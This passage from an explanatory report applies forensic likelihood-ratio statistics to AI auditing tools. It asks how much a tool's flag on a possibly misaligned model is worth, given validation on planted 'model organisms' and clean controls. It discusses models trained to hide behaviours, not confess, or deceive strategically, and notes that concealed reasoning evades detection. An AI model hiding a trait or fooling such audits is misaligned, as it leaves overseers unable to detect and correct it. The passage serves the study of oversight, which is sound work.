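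The larger difficulty is estimating ρ, often from a handful of groups. In the three runs of *Localize-and-Detect*, each clean model forms a group of three verdicts. Averaged over the four false alarms, 75% of the same model's other verdicts were also false alarms, compared with 2.8% of all verdicts. That implies a ρ of about 0.74, so the 144 verdicts are equivalent to about 58 independent ones, not many more than the 48 models. But only two models raised false alarms, and a third could change the estimate considerably. These runs also provide no estimate of how strongly the 48 models resemble one another, because they all belong to a single family.

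Even a low correlation can greatly reduce the number of independent cases when the groups are large. For the false confessions that Cooney and colleagues recorded, a standard analysis of variance gives a correlation ρ of about 0.14. Each model answered 160 questions, so the 480 answers carry about as much information as 20 answers from unrelated models. This estimate is based on only three models, two of which are closely related.

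In the running example, the counts can't provide a useful estimate of ρ. The tool raised no false alarms in any of the eight groups, which could mean that false alarms are rare everywhere, or that they cluster in a few kinds of model that the groups happened not to include. An investigator would have to estimate ρ from tests of similar tools, or from the tool's underlying scores if it produces any.

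With a *hierarchical model*, the statistician doesn't have to choose one value of ρ in advance. The model gives each group its own false-alarm rate and treats these rates as draws from a shared distribution whose average and spread are unknown. The statistician sets a prior for the average and spread, updates it with the results from every group, and calculates the probability of a false alarm on a clean model from a new group. If the groups are alike, the calculation treats the controls almost as independent cases, but if they differ a lot, the number of groups matters most. The method can also handle groups of unequal size, and AI models that share a base with some models in the set and a training recipe with others.

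This method accounts for the uncertainty about ρ but does not make up for the missing data. With eight groups and no false alarms, the result can range from about 9 to 36 depending on the prior for the spread. The formula is easier to check, and a report that gave the ratio for several values of ρ would show the same dependence.

### Tuning a tool on its own test models

A tool can also look better than it is if its makers developed it on the models in the validation set. Suppose they try 20 versions, each with a true false-alarm rate of 5%, and keep one that raises no false alarms on the 40 controls. Each version has a 13% chance of raising none, but if the results are independent, the chance that at least one of the 20 raises none is 94%. With a detection rate of 90%, the tool's true ratio is 18, but the makers would report an integrated ratio of 36. Versions of one tool usually make similar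 mistakes, which lowers the 94%, but a reader who doesn't know how many versions were tried can't correct the reported ratio.

Tuning a single threshold can be less harmful. If the makers set it just above the highest score among the 40 controls, they are certain to see no false alarms. But a new control of the same kind has a 1 in 41 chance of scoring higher than all 40. A flat prior gives almost the same average false-alarm rate, 1 in 42, while a Jeffreys prior gives 1 in 82, which is half what it should be.

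Anthropic used 12 of the AuditBench models, covering six behaviours, to choose settings such as how strongly to alter a model's internal states. The published averages include those 12 models and 12 others that have the same six behaviours, so the others are not a fully independent test either. An outsider could use the 32 models with the remaining eight behaviours, which were not used to choose settings, although these models share a base model and training recipes with the others.

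Kane and colleagues tried their method with up to nine shares of the parameters and looked for those that separated organisms from controls. For most behaviours in the matched pairs, the best range was 3 to 10%, but for one it was 10 to 50%. An auditor with a new system would not know which share to use, and could probably expect worse results than those at the best setting.

The choice of test models can have the same effect. Before their experiment, Kane and colleagues selected AuditBench models that showed their behaviour clearly. They registered the criteria in advance, so they could not drop models after seeing the results, but the method may do worse on subtler cases. Cooney and colleagues removed any of their organisms' replies in which the written reasoning showed no clear sign of the hidden belief. A detector that reads that reasoning then scored 82%, far above the others, and they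 acknowledge that this selection partly explains its success.

Goyal and colleagues used a better arrangement in their fairness task, with 1,155 of the 1,650 small models for training and the rest for validation and testing. With language models, developers would also need to put each model family entirely in one set. If they tune a tool on some variants of a base model and test it on others, the test models will share peculiarities with those used for tuning.

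### What a validation set should document

To count independent cases, an outsider needs to know which models are related. For every organism and control, the makers should state the exact base model, the training method, the source of the training data and any other model whose outputs were used in training. They should also identify models that differ only in random seed. For each control, they should explain why they believe the model is clean and say whether they matched it to a particular organism.

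If the makers publish a table with one row for each test, as Lund and Iyer recommend, an outsider can also see whether the errors came from one family or from many. The makers should list the models they used to develop the tool, how many versions they tried, and which models they left out and why. Cooney and colleagues, for example, disclose that they dropped a fourteenth organism because it did not lie consistently enough to train the detectors.

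With these records, investigators can group the models in whatever way suits the system they are examining. AuditBench's 56 organisms form 14 groups by behaviour, four by training recipe and one by base model. Investigators can therefore learn a good deal from them about whether a tool works on many kinds of behaviour, but they have only one case for judging whether it works on a different base model.

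If the makers in the running example disclosed only their totals, an investigator could not rule out that all 40 controls were variants of one model. If they were, and ρ were 0.5, the 40 controls would count as about two independent cases, and the likelihood ratio of a flag would be about 3.

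## Do results on deliberately built models apply to the system under investigation?

Even if a validation set contains many unrelated models, its results can be a poor guide to the system under investigation. Researchers planted the trait in the model organisms, whereas a real system would probably acquire it by accident during ordinary training. The system under investigation may also be larger than the model organisms, or its developer may have trained it for a different use.

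### The relevant population and the conditions of the case

*Consensus on validation of forensic voice comparison* (Morrison, Enzinger and colleagues, 2021) gives guidance on this problem for experts who compare voices. It recommends that test recordings represent the relevant population and reflect the conditions of the case. For example, if the case involves a noisy telephone call and a clear police interview, each test pair should consist of one recording of each kind. Deciding whether the data are similar enough to the case is a subjective judgement. The expert should tell the court this, describe the data and explain the decision. An expert who can't obtain similar enough data should not compare the recordings.

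Some practitioners dispute that validation must take one form. *Realistic solutions for practising forensic scientists* (2023), a reply to Morrison, defends a method that relies on a trained listener and proposes testing the competence of the person who uses it. An auditor could also test the team that runs a tool, but would still need models whose true condition somebody knows.

For a breach finding, the detection rate should be measured on systems that have the trait and resemble the one under investigation. There is no known collection of frontier models confirmed to have become misaligned naturally. Few frontier models exist, developers try to remove such traits when they find them, and a system that hides a trait well may never be identified. Researchers therefore build their own examples. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), for instance, uses small data sets to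 produce four kinds of failure, such as agreeing with users who are wrong.

Under the rule for voice comparison, an auditor in this position might have to stop. That rule is reasonable when an expert can record more speakers, but it would exclude almost any tool's result on a frontier system. An auditor who continues needs some idea of how much the mismatch matters.

### Traces of narrow training

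Researchers usually make a model organism by *fine-tuning* a finished model, which means training it further, often on examples of a single behaviour. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can make the behaviour unusually easy to find. The 33 organisms studied include models trained to believe false facts, give risky financial advice or keep a word secret.

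They ran each organism and the original model on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text unrelated to the planted behaviour. At each of the first five tokens, they subtracted the original model's internal states, or *activations*, from the organism's, and averaged the differences. They translated the average difference into words, and added it to the organism's activations while it answered unrelated questions. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the words were about cooking, and the answers turned into recipes.

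An AI agent given these results and five prompts to the two models identified the general purpose of the training for 91% of the organisms. The best agent without the results did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts. By contrast, broad training of the kind that turns a raw language model into a chat assistant left little or no trace.

Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. The training examples all concern the same subject, so the model can do better on them by always favouring it. When they removed the trace, the models did worse on the training examples, and two of the three models they tested did better on other text. Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the trace, though in some models it also weakened the planted belief.

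A tool that relies on such traces might miss a trait that arose during broad training, and it might flag a harmless model that a company had recently fine-tuned on, say, its insurance policies. The clean controls would reveal such false alarms only if some of them had also had narrow training. Anthropic trained the AuditBench models not to confess because models that confess freely are trivial to detect, but a model that does not confess in conversation can still carry a trace in its activations.

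### How the training method affects audits

Szablewski and colleagues tried a more realistic way to plant a behaviour. They altered some of the data in one stage of a model's original training to favour the behaviour, rather than fine-tuning the finished model. The resulting model organisms were often harder to interpret than those fine-tuned afterwards, though usually easier than the distilled ones.

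The differences between the other methods were less consistent. A method that made one behaviour easy to find could make another hard to find, and the ranking of the methods also changed with the tool and the base model. An auditor therefore can't reduce a detection rate measured on fine-tuned model organisms by a standard amount. The models also had only about a billion parameters and harmless quirks, so the effects may differ in size in a frontier system.

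For *How to train your model organism*, researchers at Northeastern University built organisms with more serious faults. They trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B to have one of three biases when answering medical questions: diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis more readily in women, choosing aggressive treatment for young patients, or giving Asian patients low doses. An AI agent then audited the 163 versions that showed their bias reliably enough. For each version, the agent started with ten biased answers and had 15 turns to ask questions. Another model scored the agent's conclusion from 1 to 5, and the researchers repeated each audit three times.

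The training had taught the models which answer to choose, but not how to explain it. When the researchers asked for step-by-step reasoning, some organisms gave the patient's sex, age or race as a reason and others did not. The more often an organism did this, the better the agent performed using conversation alone, with a correlation of 0.79. A system that conceals its reasons would presumably be much harder to catch than an organism that states its bias openly, so a detection rate measured on such organisms may overstate how often the agent would catch that system.

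Realistic organisms may not always be harder to audit. The researchers also examined 19 of the organisms that Szablewski and colleagues had built. One tool, which translates a model's internal activations into words, revealed more about those that had kept more of the original model's general knowledge. Among the researchers' own organisms, a similar tool revealed more about the racial bias in models that had kept more medical knowledge, but less about the gender bias in models that were better at conversation. The researchers acknowledge that these are only correlations, and that developers could optimise for the measures of realism without making organisms more realistic.

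The two groups also disagree about a remedy. Minder and colleagues advise mixing in as much unrelated data as possible, while *How to train your model organism* advises against mixing in chat data unless there is another reason to. In all six of its comparisons, mixing made the models' written reasoning easier to tell apart from the original model's. The paper instead recommends averaging the organism's parameters with the original model's.

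All 163 audited models had a planted bias, so the audits do not measure the false-alarm rate. Most research on how realistic model organisms are has the same limitation, although the false-alarm rate matters more for a flag's likelihood ratio.

### Do the organisms really have the trait?

An organism may also lack the trait that its makers think they planted. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) discuss this problem for tools meant to detect strategic deception in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. A system deceives strategically when it tries to create a false belief to achieve something. They argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest.

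A false statement may be a reflex, a difficulty that Cooney and colleagues also raised. Suppose a developer trains a model to answer incorrectly whenever the user's name is Alice. The model may have no plan to mislead Alice, just as an opossum that plays dead need not have any idea what its predator believes. If a detector works on this model, that shows only that it can detect a trained reflex.

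The model may also be playing a role. In one test, the model is cast as a secret agent guarding classified documents, and the President asks whether they are safe after a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that they were, but described its own posture and racing pulse as if writing a story. When Smith and colleagues asked several models about prompts of this kind, most rated them much less plausible than prompts from real users.

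A prompt can also change what a model appears to believe. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it usually still claimed to be Qwen after they invited it to stop role-playing, so the claim may have been a mistake rather than a lie.

Researchers can avoid some of this ambiguity by using only cases where the model's written reasoning states an intention to deceive. But a model that deceives without writing down its plan would then count as honest, so the test would not show whether the tool can catch it. If researchers instead use fine-tuning to teach the model a belief, they still have to check whether the model holds it, which is harder if they have also trained the model to hide it. Misbehaviour outside the laboratory is often at least as hard to label, because it has more possible explanations. In 2025, Smith and colleagues thought it quite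 possible that current models did not strategically deceive anyone in natural settings.

They do not claim that detectors will fail on real strategic deception. Their point is that nobody can yet test whether they work.

Suppose an investigator in the running example decides that none of the 20 organisms really has the trait, and returns to treating every detection rate as equally plausible. The average detection rate falls from 86.4% to 50%, and the integrated likelihood ratio of a flag falls from 36 to 21. The ratio for a clean result changes from about 1/7 to about 1/2, so a clean result becomes very weak evidence of innocence. Even with this extreme doubt, a flag keeps more than half its likelihood ratio, provided the false-alarm rate is right.

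### Including the doubt in the ratio

The investigator can include doubt about the false-alarm rate by averaging, as for any other uncertainty about the rates. Suppose there is a 95% chance that the results on the 40 controls apply to systems like the one under investigation. There is a 5% chance that they don't, and that the tool flags half of all clean systems of this kind. Then:

probability of a flag if the system is clean = (0.95 × 2.38%) + (0.05 × 50%) = 4.76%

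Dividing the average detection rate of 86.4% by the false positive rate of 4.76% gives a likelihood ratio of 18, half the original 36. More than half of the 4.76% comes from a possibility that the investigator considers unlikely. If the tool also caught only half of the misaligned systems in that case, the ratio would hardly change.

The doubt also limits the ratio. However many controls the makers test, the second term stays at 2.5%. No tool can detect more than 100% of misaligned systems, so the ratio can't exceed 1/0.025, or 40. With a detection rate of 86.4%, it can't exceed 35. The next table shows the ratio for different amounts of doubt, assuming that the tool raises no false alarms on the controls:

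| Clean controls | No doubt | 1% chance that the results do not apply | 5% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 36 | 30 | 18 | 7.3 |
| 400 | 347 | 116 | 32 | 8.5 |
| 4,000 | 3,456 | 165 | 34 | 8.6 |
| Unlimited | no limit | 173 | 35 | 8.6 |

If there is a 5% chance that results on the controls don't apply to the system under investigation, testing 4,000 controls instead of 40 less than doubles the likelihood ratio. Testing more controls of the same kind doesn't reduce that chance, because the tool would clear them whether or not it would also clear systems like the one under investigation.

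Doubt about the detection rate limits the strength of a clean result in the same way. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the tool misses every naturally misaligned system. A misaligned system then has at least a 10% chance of passing, so the ratio for a clean result can't fall below 1/10, however many organisms the tool has caught. In the running example, the ratio rises from about 1/7 to about 1/4. Research on how organisms are built mostly bears on doubt about the detection rate, so it matters most to a developer who offers a clean result as evidence of safety.

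### Laboratory error in DNA evidence

DNA evidence has a similar limit. A laboratory may report a match between an innocent suspect and a crime-scene stain because the suspect happens to have the same profile as the real source, or because someone made a mistake, such as switching two samples. If the laboratory always reports a true match, the likelihood ratio of a reported match is:

1 / (*c* + *e*(1 − *c*))

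Here *c* is the probability of a coincidental match and *e* is the probability that the laboratory reports a match between two different profiles. If *c* is one in a billion and *e* is one in 1,000, the likelihood ratio is about 1,000 rather than a billion. It would be almost the same if *c* were one in a million, so testing more DNA markers would add almost nothing. If the prior odds were 1 to 1,000, perhaps because the police found the suspect by searching a large database, the reported match would raise the probability that he left the stain to only about 50%.

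Such errors have sent innocent people to prison. In 1993 a jury in Oklahoma convicted Timothy Durham of rape after a laboratory reported a DNA match, even though eleven witnesses placed him in another state. The laboratory had failed to separate the victim's DNA from the attacker's, and the mixture looked like Durham's profile. Later tests excluded him, and he left prison in 1997.

A laboratory's error rate plays the same part in the formula as the 2.5% in the running example, but the laboratory has a better chance of measuring it. An outside body can send the laboratory realistic samples with known answers, without telling the staff that they are tests, and count the mistakes. An auditor can estimate its false alarm rate in a similar way if clean systems of the right kind are available, but can't yet estimate how often it misses natural misalignment.

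### One blended ratio or several?

Both the 5% and the 50% in this calculation are guesses. If the tool would flag only 20% of clean systems when the results don't apply, the ratio is 26 instead of 18, and if it would flag all of them, the ratio is 12. A report that gives only the number 18 makes these guesses look like measurements. It also mixes an uncheckable opinion with counts that anyone can check.

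An expert could instead state each assumption and give a ratio for it, as in a small version of Lund and Iyer's lattice of assumptions. In the running example, the ratio is 36 if the results on the controls apply. If they don't, and the tool flags half of clean systems, the ratio is 1.7. A reader who knows more about the system under investigation can then decide how much weight to give each case. This also shows that the disagreement is about whether the test models resemble the system, which no calculation from the 60 test results can settle.

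But the reader still has to combine the cases to reach a decision, and could easily get this wrong. Averaging the two ratios with weights of 95% and 5% gives 34, almost twice the correct figure. As with other unknown rates, the reader must average the probabilities of a flag before dividing. An expert who gives separate ratios should therefore also give the detection and false-alarm rates behind each one.

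An expert who reports only the ratio of 36 assumes that there is no chance of a mismatch, and the evidence on model organisms gives little support for that. An expert who is unwilling to defend 5% could show the ratios for 1%, 5% and 20%. In the running example these are 30, 18 and 7, so the strength of the evidence depends heavily on a judgement that the expert should state.

### Evidence that would reduce the doubt

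Tests on a few clean systems that resemble the one under investigation would help more than thousands of tests on systems that don't. Suppose the auditors find five such clean systems and the tool flags none of them. If the tool flagged half of all such systems, it would miss all five only about 3% of the time. The result therefore reduces the 5% doubt to about 0.2%, and the likelihood ratio rises from 18 to 39. This calculation assumes the five systems are unrelated. If they were so alike that they amounted to a single case, the ratio would rise only to 24.

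The auditors might not be sure that the five systems were clean, but they could still get an upper limit on the false alarm rate by running the tool on many deployed systems. If it flagged 4 of 200, and the auditors were confident that at least 150 were clean, then at most 4 clean systems were flagged, a rate of at most 2.7%. If some of the flagged systems were misaligned, counting all 4 as false alarms would overstate the rate, which would not exaggerate the evidence against a developer.

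Matched controls can show whether a tool is only detecting recent training. Kane and colleagues trained each of their five controls on the same user prompts as the corresponding organism, but with well-behaved answers. A tool that reacted to the extra training would flag both the organisms and the controls. If the tool flags only the organisms, the investigator has less reason to fear that it will flag any narrowly trained system.

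Developers could measure the detection rate on models given the same trait by several methods, including changing the original training data. Morrison and colleagues allow an expert to extrapolate from several sets of conditions if the expert explains how. Extrapolating to natural misalignment would be more plausible if the tool did equally well on every method. If it did worse as the methods became more realistic, its overall detection rate would probably be too high for a real case.

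The most direct evidence would come from testing audit tools on systems confirmed to have become misaligned without anyone intending it. A developer that discovered such a system without using the tools could keep a copy for testing them. Researchers would first need to establish why the system behaved as it did. Smith and colleagues recommend placing a model in closely related situations, changing what it has reason to believe, and observing whether its behaviour changes as it would if the model were following a deliberate strategy. If an audit tool then caught even one confirmed case, the investigator could rule out that it misses every naturally misaligned system. Measuring how often the tool succeeds would take many more cases.

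## When does uncertainty about the ratio change a decision?

Taroni and colleagues asked why anyone needs to know how reliable a likelihood ratio is. This information matters to someone who could order more tests or will use the same tool again, but a decision-maker who must act at once on a single flag doesn't need it. Some people also want the information so they can give the accused the benefit of the doubt.

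### One flag and one immediate decision

Suppose an investigator in the running example puts the odds of a breach at 1 to 20 before running the tool. A flag with an integrated likelihood ratio of 36 raises the odds to about 1.8 to 1, a probability of 64%. The 95% credible interval for the ratio runs from about 10 to 1,400, which corresponds to probabilities from 33% to 99%.

The investigator should use 64%, because only the average rates matter for a single flag. If 1,000 systems have the trait and 20,000 do not, an average detection rate of 86.4% and an average false-alarm rate of 2.38% mean the investigator should expect about 864 correct flags and 476 false ones, so 64% of the flags would be correct.

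A decision-maker who maximises expected value multiplies the harm from each possible error by its probability and chooses the action with the lower total. If a wrongful finding is four times as bad as a missed breach, they should find a breach only when its probability exceeds 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. At 64%, they should not find a breach in that case, but they should if both errors are equally bad. Neither calculation uses the width of the interval.

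Doctors have the same problem with a new test for a rare disease. *The First Positive* (2000) uses a prior distribution for the false-positive rate, as the investigator does here, to interpret a positive result from a test with no observed false positives. *On Uncertainty in Medical Testing* (2004) shows that, under certain independence assumptions, a doctor can put the expected values of the test's error rates into the standard Bayesian formula for a patient's probability of disease.

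Those assumptions can fail. Suppose the investigator chose prior odds of 1 to 20 because the same tool had flagged about 5% of the systems in an earlier survey. If the tool's false-alarm rate is high, most of those flags were false and the trait is rarer than the investigator thinks. The right prior odds then depend on the false-alarm rate, so the investigator can't average over the false-alarm rate while holding the prior odds fixed.

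An investigator who instead calculated the probability of a breach for each plausible pair of rates and averaged the results would get about 70%. This repeats the earlier mistake of averaging the ratios, because it ignores that tools with high false-alarm rates produce more flags.

### Whether to test further

An investigator who can postpone the decision has to judge whether more testing is worthwhile. The integrated ratio alone doesn't show how far new results might move it. Slooten and Berger point out that the distribution for an unknown rate gives a probability for any set of future observations, such as three people with a certain DNA profile among the next ten. The expert can therefore calculate how likely each possible result is and what the new ratio would be.

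In their DNA formula, a database of 100 people without the profile gives a ratio of 51.5. If the expert adds one more person, there is a 99% chance that this person also lacks the profile, which raises the ratio to 52, and a 1% chance that the person has it, which lowers the ratio to about 35. On average the ratio rises by 0.33.

The same method works for the running example. If the makers test the tool on 100 more clean controls, the chance of no false alarm is 41/141, or 29%, and the ratio would then rise to about 123. The table gives the other possibilities:

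| False alarms in 100 more controls | Chance, from the validation set alone | Chance, after the flag | New ratio | New probability of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29% | 22% | 123 | 86% |
| 1 | 21% | 18% | 61 | 75% |
| 2 | 15% | 14% | 41 | 67% |
| 3 | 11% | 11% | 31 | 61% |
| 4 or more | 25% | 35% | 25 or less | 55% or less |

The two columns of chances differ because the flag on the system under investigation may be a false alarm, which would suggest that the tool raises false alarms more often. The first column is for someone planning the tests before running the tool on the system, and the second is for someone who has already seen the flag and started with odds of 1 to 20.

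An investigator should not expect more data to strengthen the case against the developer, even though the average of the new ratios, weighted by the chances from the validation set alone, is about 62, well above the present 36. The average of the new probabilities, weighted by the chances that apply after the flag, is still 64%. Slooten and Berger argue that an expert who was certain that more data would strengthen the evidence would not have summarised the present data properly.

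More testing is valuable only if it could change the decision. The person who considers a wrongful finding four times as bad as a missed breach needs odds above 4 to 1. Forty more controls could not change that person's decision, because even with no false alarms they would raise the odds only to 3.5 to 1. A hundred more could, because with no false alarms they would raise the odds to about 6 to 1.

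Without those 100 tests, the decision-maker makes no finding, and the expected loss is 0.64 times the loss from a missed breach. If the tests produce no false alarm, the probability of a breach rises to 86%. In units of the loss from a missed breach, the expected loss would then be 0.86 without a finding and 4 × 0.14, or 0.56, with one. Making the finding would therefore reduce the expected loss by 0.30. The tests have a 22% chance of producing this result, so they are worth about 6.5% of the loss from a missed breach. They are not worth running if their total burden, including expense and any harm from delay, is greater than that.

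Testing more model organisms would be almost useless here, because even if the tool flagged all of 100 new ones, the ratio would rise only from 36 to 41. Lund and Iyer call the amount of validation data a cost-benefit decision, and the example shows how much that decision depends on who makes it. If both errors were equally bad, the present evidence would already justify a finding, and more controls would be worth testing only because six or more false alarms in 100 would reverse that finding.

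### Using the same tool again

Two experts in an earlier example both calculated a ratio of 18 for one flag from a tool with a 90% detection rate. One was certain that the false-alarm rate was 5%, and the other thought it equally likely to be 1% or 9%. Their ratios differ if the tool flags two systems and the question is whether both are misaligned or both are clean. The first expert's ratio is then 18 squared, or 324. The second's is 198, because two false alarms are not very surprising if the rate is 9%.

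In the running example, suppose the developer deployed two models and the investigators know that either both have the trait or neither does. The tool flags both. If the flags are independent once the tool's rates are known, the probability of two flags is the square of the rate. The rate is unknown, so the investigator must average its square. For a beta distribution with parameters *a* and *b*, that average, called the second moment, is:

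average of the squared rate = *a*(*a* + 1) / ((*a* + *b*)(*a* + *b* + 1))

With flat priors, the detection rate has parameters 19 and 3 and the false-alarm rate has parameters 1 and 41. This gives:

probability of two flags if both are misaligned = (19 × 20) / (22 × 23) = 0.751

probability of two flags if both are clean = (1 × 2) / (42 × 43) = 0.00111

Dividing the average squared detection rate by the average squared false-alarm rate gives a joint likelihood ratio of about 678. Squaring the ratio for one flag would give 1,316, almost twice as much. The results differ because the average of a squared quantity exceeds the square of its average by the variance. The variance is negligible for the detection rate, but for the false-alarm rate it is nearly as large as the square of the average, so it almost doubles the denominator.

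The investigator can get the same answer by taking the flags one at a time. The first has a ratio of 36. If both models are clean, that flag was a false alarm, and the average false-alarm rate rises from 1/42 to 2/43. If both are misaligned, it was a correct detection, and the average detection rate rises slightly, from 19/22 to 20/23. The ratio for the second flag is therefore (20/23) / (2/43), or 18.7, and 36.3 × 18.7 is 678. Each further flag adds less:

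| Systems flagged | Ratio for the latest flag | Joint ratio | Ratio for one flag, multiplied by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| 2 | 19 | 678 | 1,316 |
| 3 | 13 | 8,700 | 48,000 |
| 5 | 8 | 700,000 | 63 million |

The correction is smaller for clean results. Two clean results have a joint likelihood ratio of about 1/40, while squaring the ratio for a single clean result gives 1/51.

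The assumption of independence is doubtful for two models that one developer built in the same way. This question arises most naturally for such models because they are the most likely to share the trait or its absence, but they would probably also share harmless peculiarities that set off the tool. If the tool always gave both models the same result, the second flag would add no evidence and the joint ratio would still be 36. For closely related models, 678 is best treated as an upper limit.

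Flagging a second system can lower the probability that the first is misaligned. If the two systems come from unrelated developers, and each has prior odds of 1 to 20 of being misaligned regardless of the other, one flag puts the probability that the first system is misaligned at 64%. After the tool also flags the second system, that probability falls to 58%, because two flags on systems that are usually clean suggest that the tool often raises false alarms. The probability that both systems are clean is then 22%, but an investigator who treated the two findings as independent would put it at 13%. A regulator that runs one tool on many developers' systems therefore cannot assess each case in isolation.

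Uncertainty about the ratio matters most when someone uses a tool to screen many systems. If a regulator screened 1,000 clean systems and knew that the false-alarm rate was 2.38%, it could expect between about 14 and 33 false alarms. If it had only the results from the 40 controls, the 95% range would be 0 to 87. If the tool then flagged 30 of 1,000 systems, the regulator could not tell whether most of the flags were correct or nearly all were false. Screening more systems would not help, because the same unknown rate would apply to them all.

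Epidemiologists faced this problem early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Gelman and Carpenter (2020), in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, warn that when a disease is rare, estimates of how many people have it can be highly sensitive to uncertainty in the test's error rates. A Stanford team tested a sample of people in Santa Clara County, California, and 1.5% were positive. The team's 95% interval for the infection rate was 0.7% to 1.8%. *Simple Bayesian analysis inference of coronavirus infection rate from the Stanford study* (2020) gives a wider interval, 0.3% to 2.4%, mostly because it allows for the possibility that the test's error rates differ between laboratories. An audit tool's error rates may likewise differ between the makers who validated it and the investigators who use it.

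To do any of these calculations, the decision-maker needs the distributions for the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, or the counts and priors behind them. The ratio of 36 isn't enough, even with an interval around it, because it doesn't separate the two rates.

### The case for acting on a lower bound

Some decision-makers may not want to maximise expected value. They might instead find a breach only if its probability exceeds 50% even at the lower end of the interval. In the running example, with prior odds of 1 to 20, the probability at the lower end is 33%, so this rule forbids a finding that the integrated ratio would allow. The rule is one way to give the accused the benefit of the doubt, as Sjerps suggested a decision-maker might.

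The best argument for such a rule is that the integrated ratio depends on a prior that the accused may not share. Replacing flat priors with Jeffreys priors raises the ratio from 36 to 72, but raises the lower end only from about 10 to 14. A developer who faces a penalty can reasonably ask for a finding that does not depend on somebody's choice of prior. An accuser would also find it harder to manipulate the lower end, because it depends mainly on how many controls the makers tested and how many the tool flagged.

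The rule also puts the burden of testing on whoever wants to use the tool. If 100 more controls produced no false alarm, the lower end would rise to about 33 and the probability at that end to 62%, which would permit a finding. An investigator who knew this in advance would have good reason to run the controls.

### The charge of incoherence

The rule leads to more errors on average. If the flat priors are sound, then among 1,000 systems that the tool has flagged, in cases with the same prior odds and test results as the running example, about 645 are misaligned and 355 are clean. An investigator who acts on the integrated ratio wrongly accuses about 355 developers. One who acts on the lower end accuses nobody but misses about 645 breaches, which is worse unless a wrongful finding is at least 1.8 times as bad as a missed breach.

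Many people would say that a wrongful finding is worse than a missed breach, but using the lower end of the interval gives that view an inconsistent weight. In the running example, the lower end is about 3.7 times smaller than the integrated ratio, so using it amounts to treating a wrongful finding as about 3.7 times as bad as a missed breach. For a tool that flagged 1,800 of 2,000 organisms and 40 of 4,000 controls, the figure is only about 1.3. An innocent developer suffers the same harm in both cases, so the weight given to that harm shouldn't depend on the size of the validation set. It would also depend on the confidence level, a choice that Biedermann and colleagues criticised as arbitrary.

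A decision-maker can avoid this by stating openly how bad each kind of error is. If a wrongful finding is four times as bad as a missed breach, the threshold is 80%, whatever the size of the validation set. The developer in the running example would still escape a finding, since 64% is below 80%, but because of a stated judgement that others could dispute. Lund and Iyer note that some scholars want to leave prior odds and the consequences of wrong decisions to decision-makers, because weighing those consequences is outside a forensic scientist's expertise. An expert who reports only the lower end of an interval has made part of that judgement without saying so.

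Stating openly how bad each kind of error would be does not remove the doubt about the prior. Taylor and Balding (2020), in *How can courts take into account the uncertainty in a likelihood ratio?*, argue against presenting a ratio with a numerical measure of its uncertainty. They would instead use sensitivity analysis to guide experts towards ratios that inform the court and are not unfair to defendants. In the running example, flat priors give a 64% probability of a breach, Morrison's weighted priors 73% and Jeffreys priors 78%. All three justify a finding at a threshold of 50% and none does at 80%, so the choice of prior matters only if the threshold lies between 64% and 78%.

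Whether the controls resemble the system under investigation can matter more than the prior. Earlier, allowing a 5% chance that the results on the controls do not apply to that system cut the ratio from 36 to 18. That lowers the probability of a breach to just under 50%, so a decision-maker with a 50% threshold would no longer find that a breach occurred.

This seems to protect the accused developer better than a lower bound does. It shows which disagreement affects the outcome, and a decision-maker who remains unsure can resolve the doubt in the developer's favour. It still depends partly on judgement, because someone has to decide which assumptions are reasonable enough to try, and a determined accuser or defender could usually find one that changes the answer.

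### Whose benefit of the doubt?

Using the lower end of the interval is cautious only from the developer's point of view. If the system has the trait, it may harm other people while it stays in use. For them, the worst plausible case is the upper end, 1,400, which makes a breach 99% probable. Guarding against the worst plausible case therefore leads to opposite actions depending on whose worst case is used, and the interval does not determine whose should come first.

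The conflict also arises when the tool does not flag the system. In the running example, the 95% credible interval for the likelihood ratio of a clean result runs from about 1/30 to 1/3. An investigator who began with even odds and always chose the end that favours the developer would put the probability of a breach at 3%, while the other end gives 24%. Accepting the lower figure means believing that the tool misses only about 3% of misaligned systems, although it missed two of the 20 organisms, so an investigator who wanted to protect the public would not start from that end.

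An AI regulator may have more than one action available, and some do more harm than others when taken by mistake. Suppose it can suspend a system for a month or impose a permanent penalty. If a needless suspension is a quarter as bad as leaving a misaligned system in use, the regulator should suspend when the probability of a breach exceeds 20%. If an undeserved penalty is nine times as bad as failing to impose a deserved one, it should impose the penalty only when that probability exceeds 90%.

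With prior odds of 1 to 20, even the lower end of the interval gives a probability of 33%, so the system should be suspended, and uncertainty about the ratio doesn't change that decision. The probability of 64% is well below the 90% needed for the penalty. To reach 90%, the regulator would need to test at least 167 more clean controls without a false alarm, and it could begin during the month's suspension.

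## How should the uncertainty be reported?

A regulator that knows only that a flag has a likelihood ratio of 36 can decide whether to suspend a system, but it cannot work out how many more clean controls to test or how much the ratio depends on the expert's prior. It needs more information to do that, which makes the report harder to read. The table shows the running example in five formats that forensic experts use or have proposed.

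| Format | Report on the flag | What the reader learns | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated ratio alone | 36 | How far to change the prior odds, given the expert's assumptions | The number of tests and the assumptions |
| Ratio with an interval | 36, with a 95% credible interval from 9.9 to 1,400 | How uncertain the tool's true ratio is after these tests | Which rate causes the uncertainty, and whether the test models resemble the system |
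| Lower bound alone | 9.9 | A value that the true ratio probably exceeds | By how much |
| Verbal scale | "Moderate support" | The rough size of the ratio | Where it lies between 10 and 100 |
| Ratio with counts and a sensitivity analysis | 36, from 18 of 20 and 0 of 40, or 10 to 72 under other assumptions | Which assumptions matter, and how to redo the calculation | What the tool found in this particular system |

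An interval shows readers that there is little data, but it usually covers only sampling error. Several statistical models can pass the same validation tests and still give different ratios in a particular case, according to slides on the NIST website. A narrow interval from one such model would make the ratio look more certain than it is.

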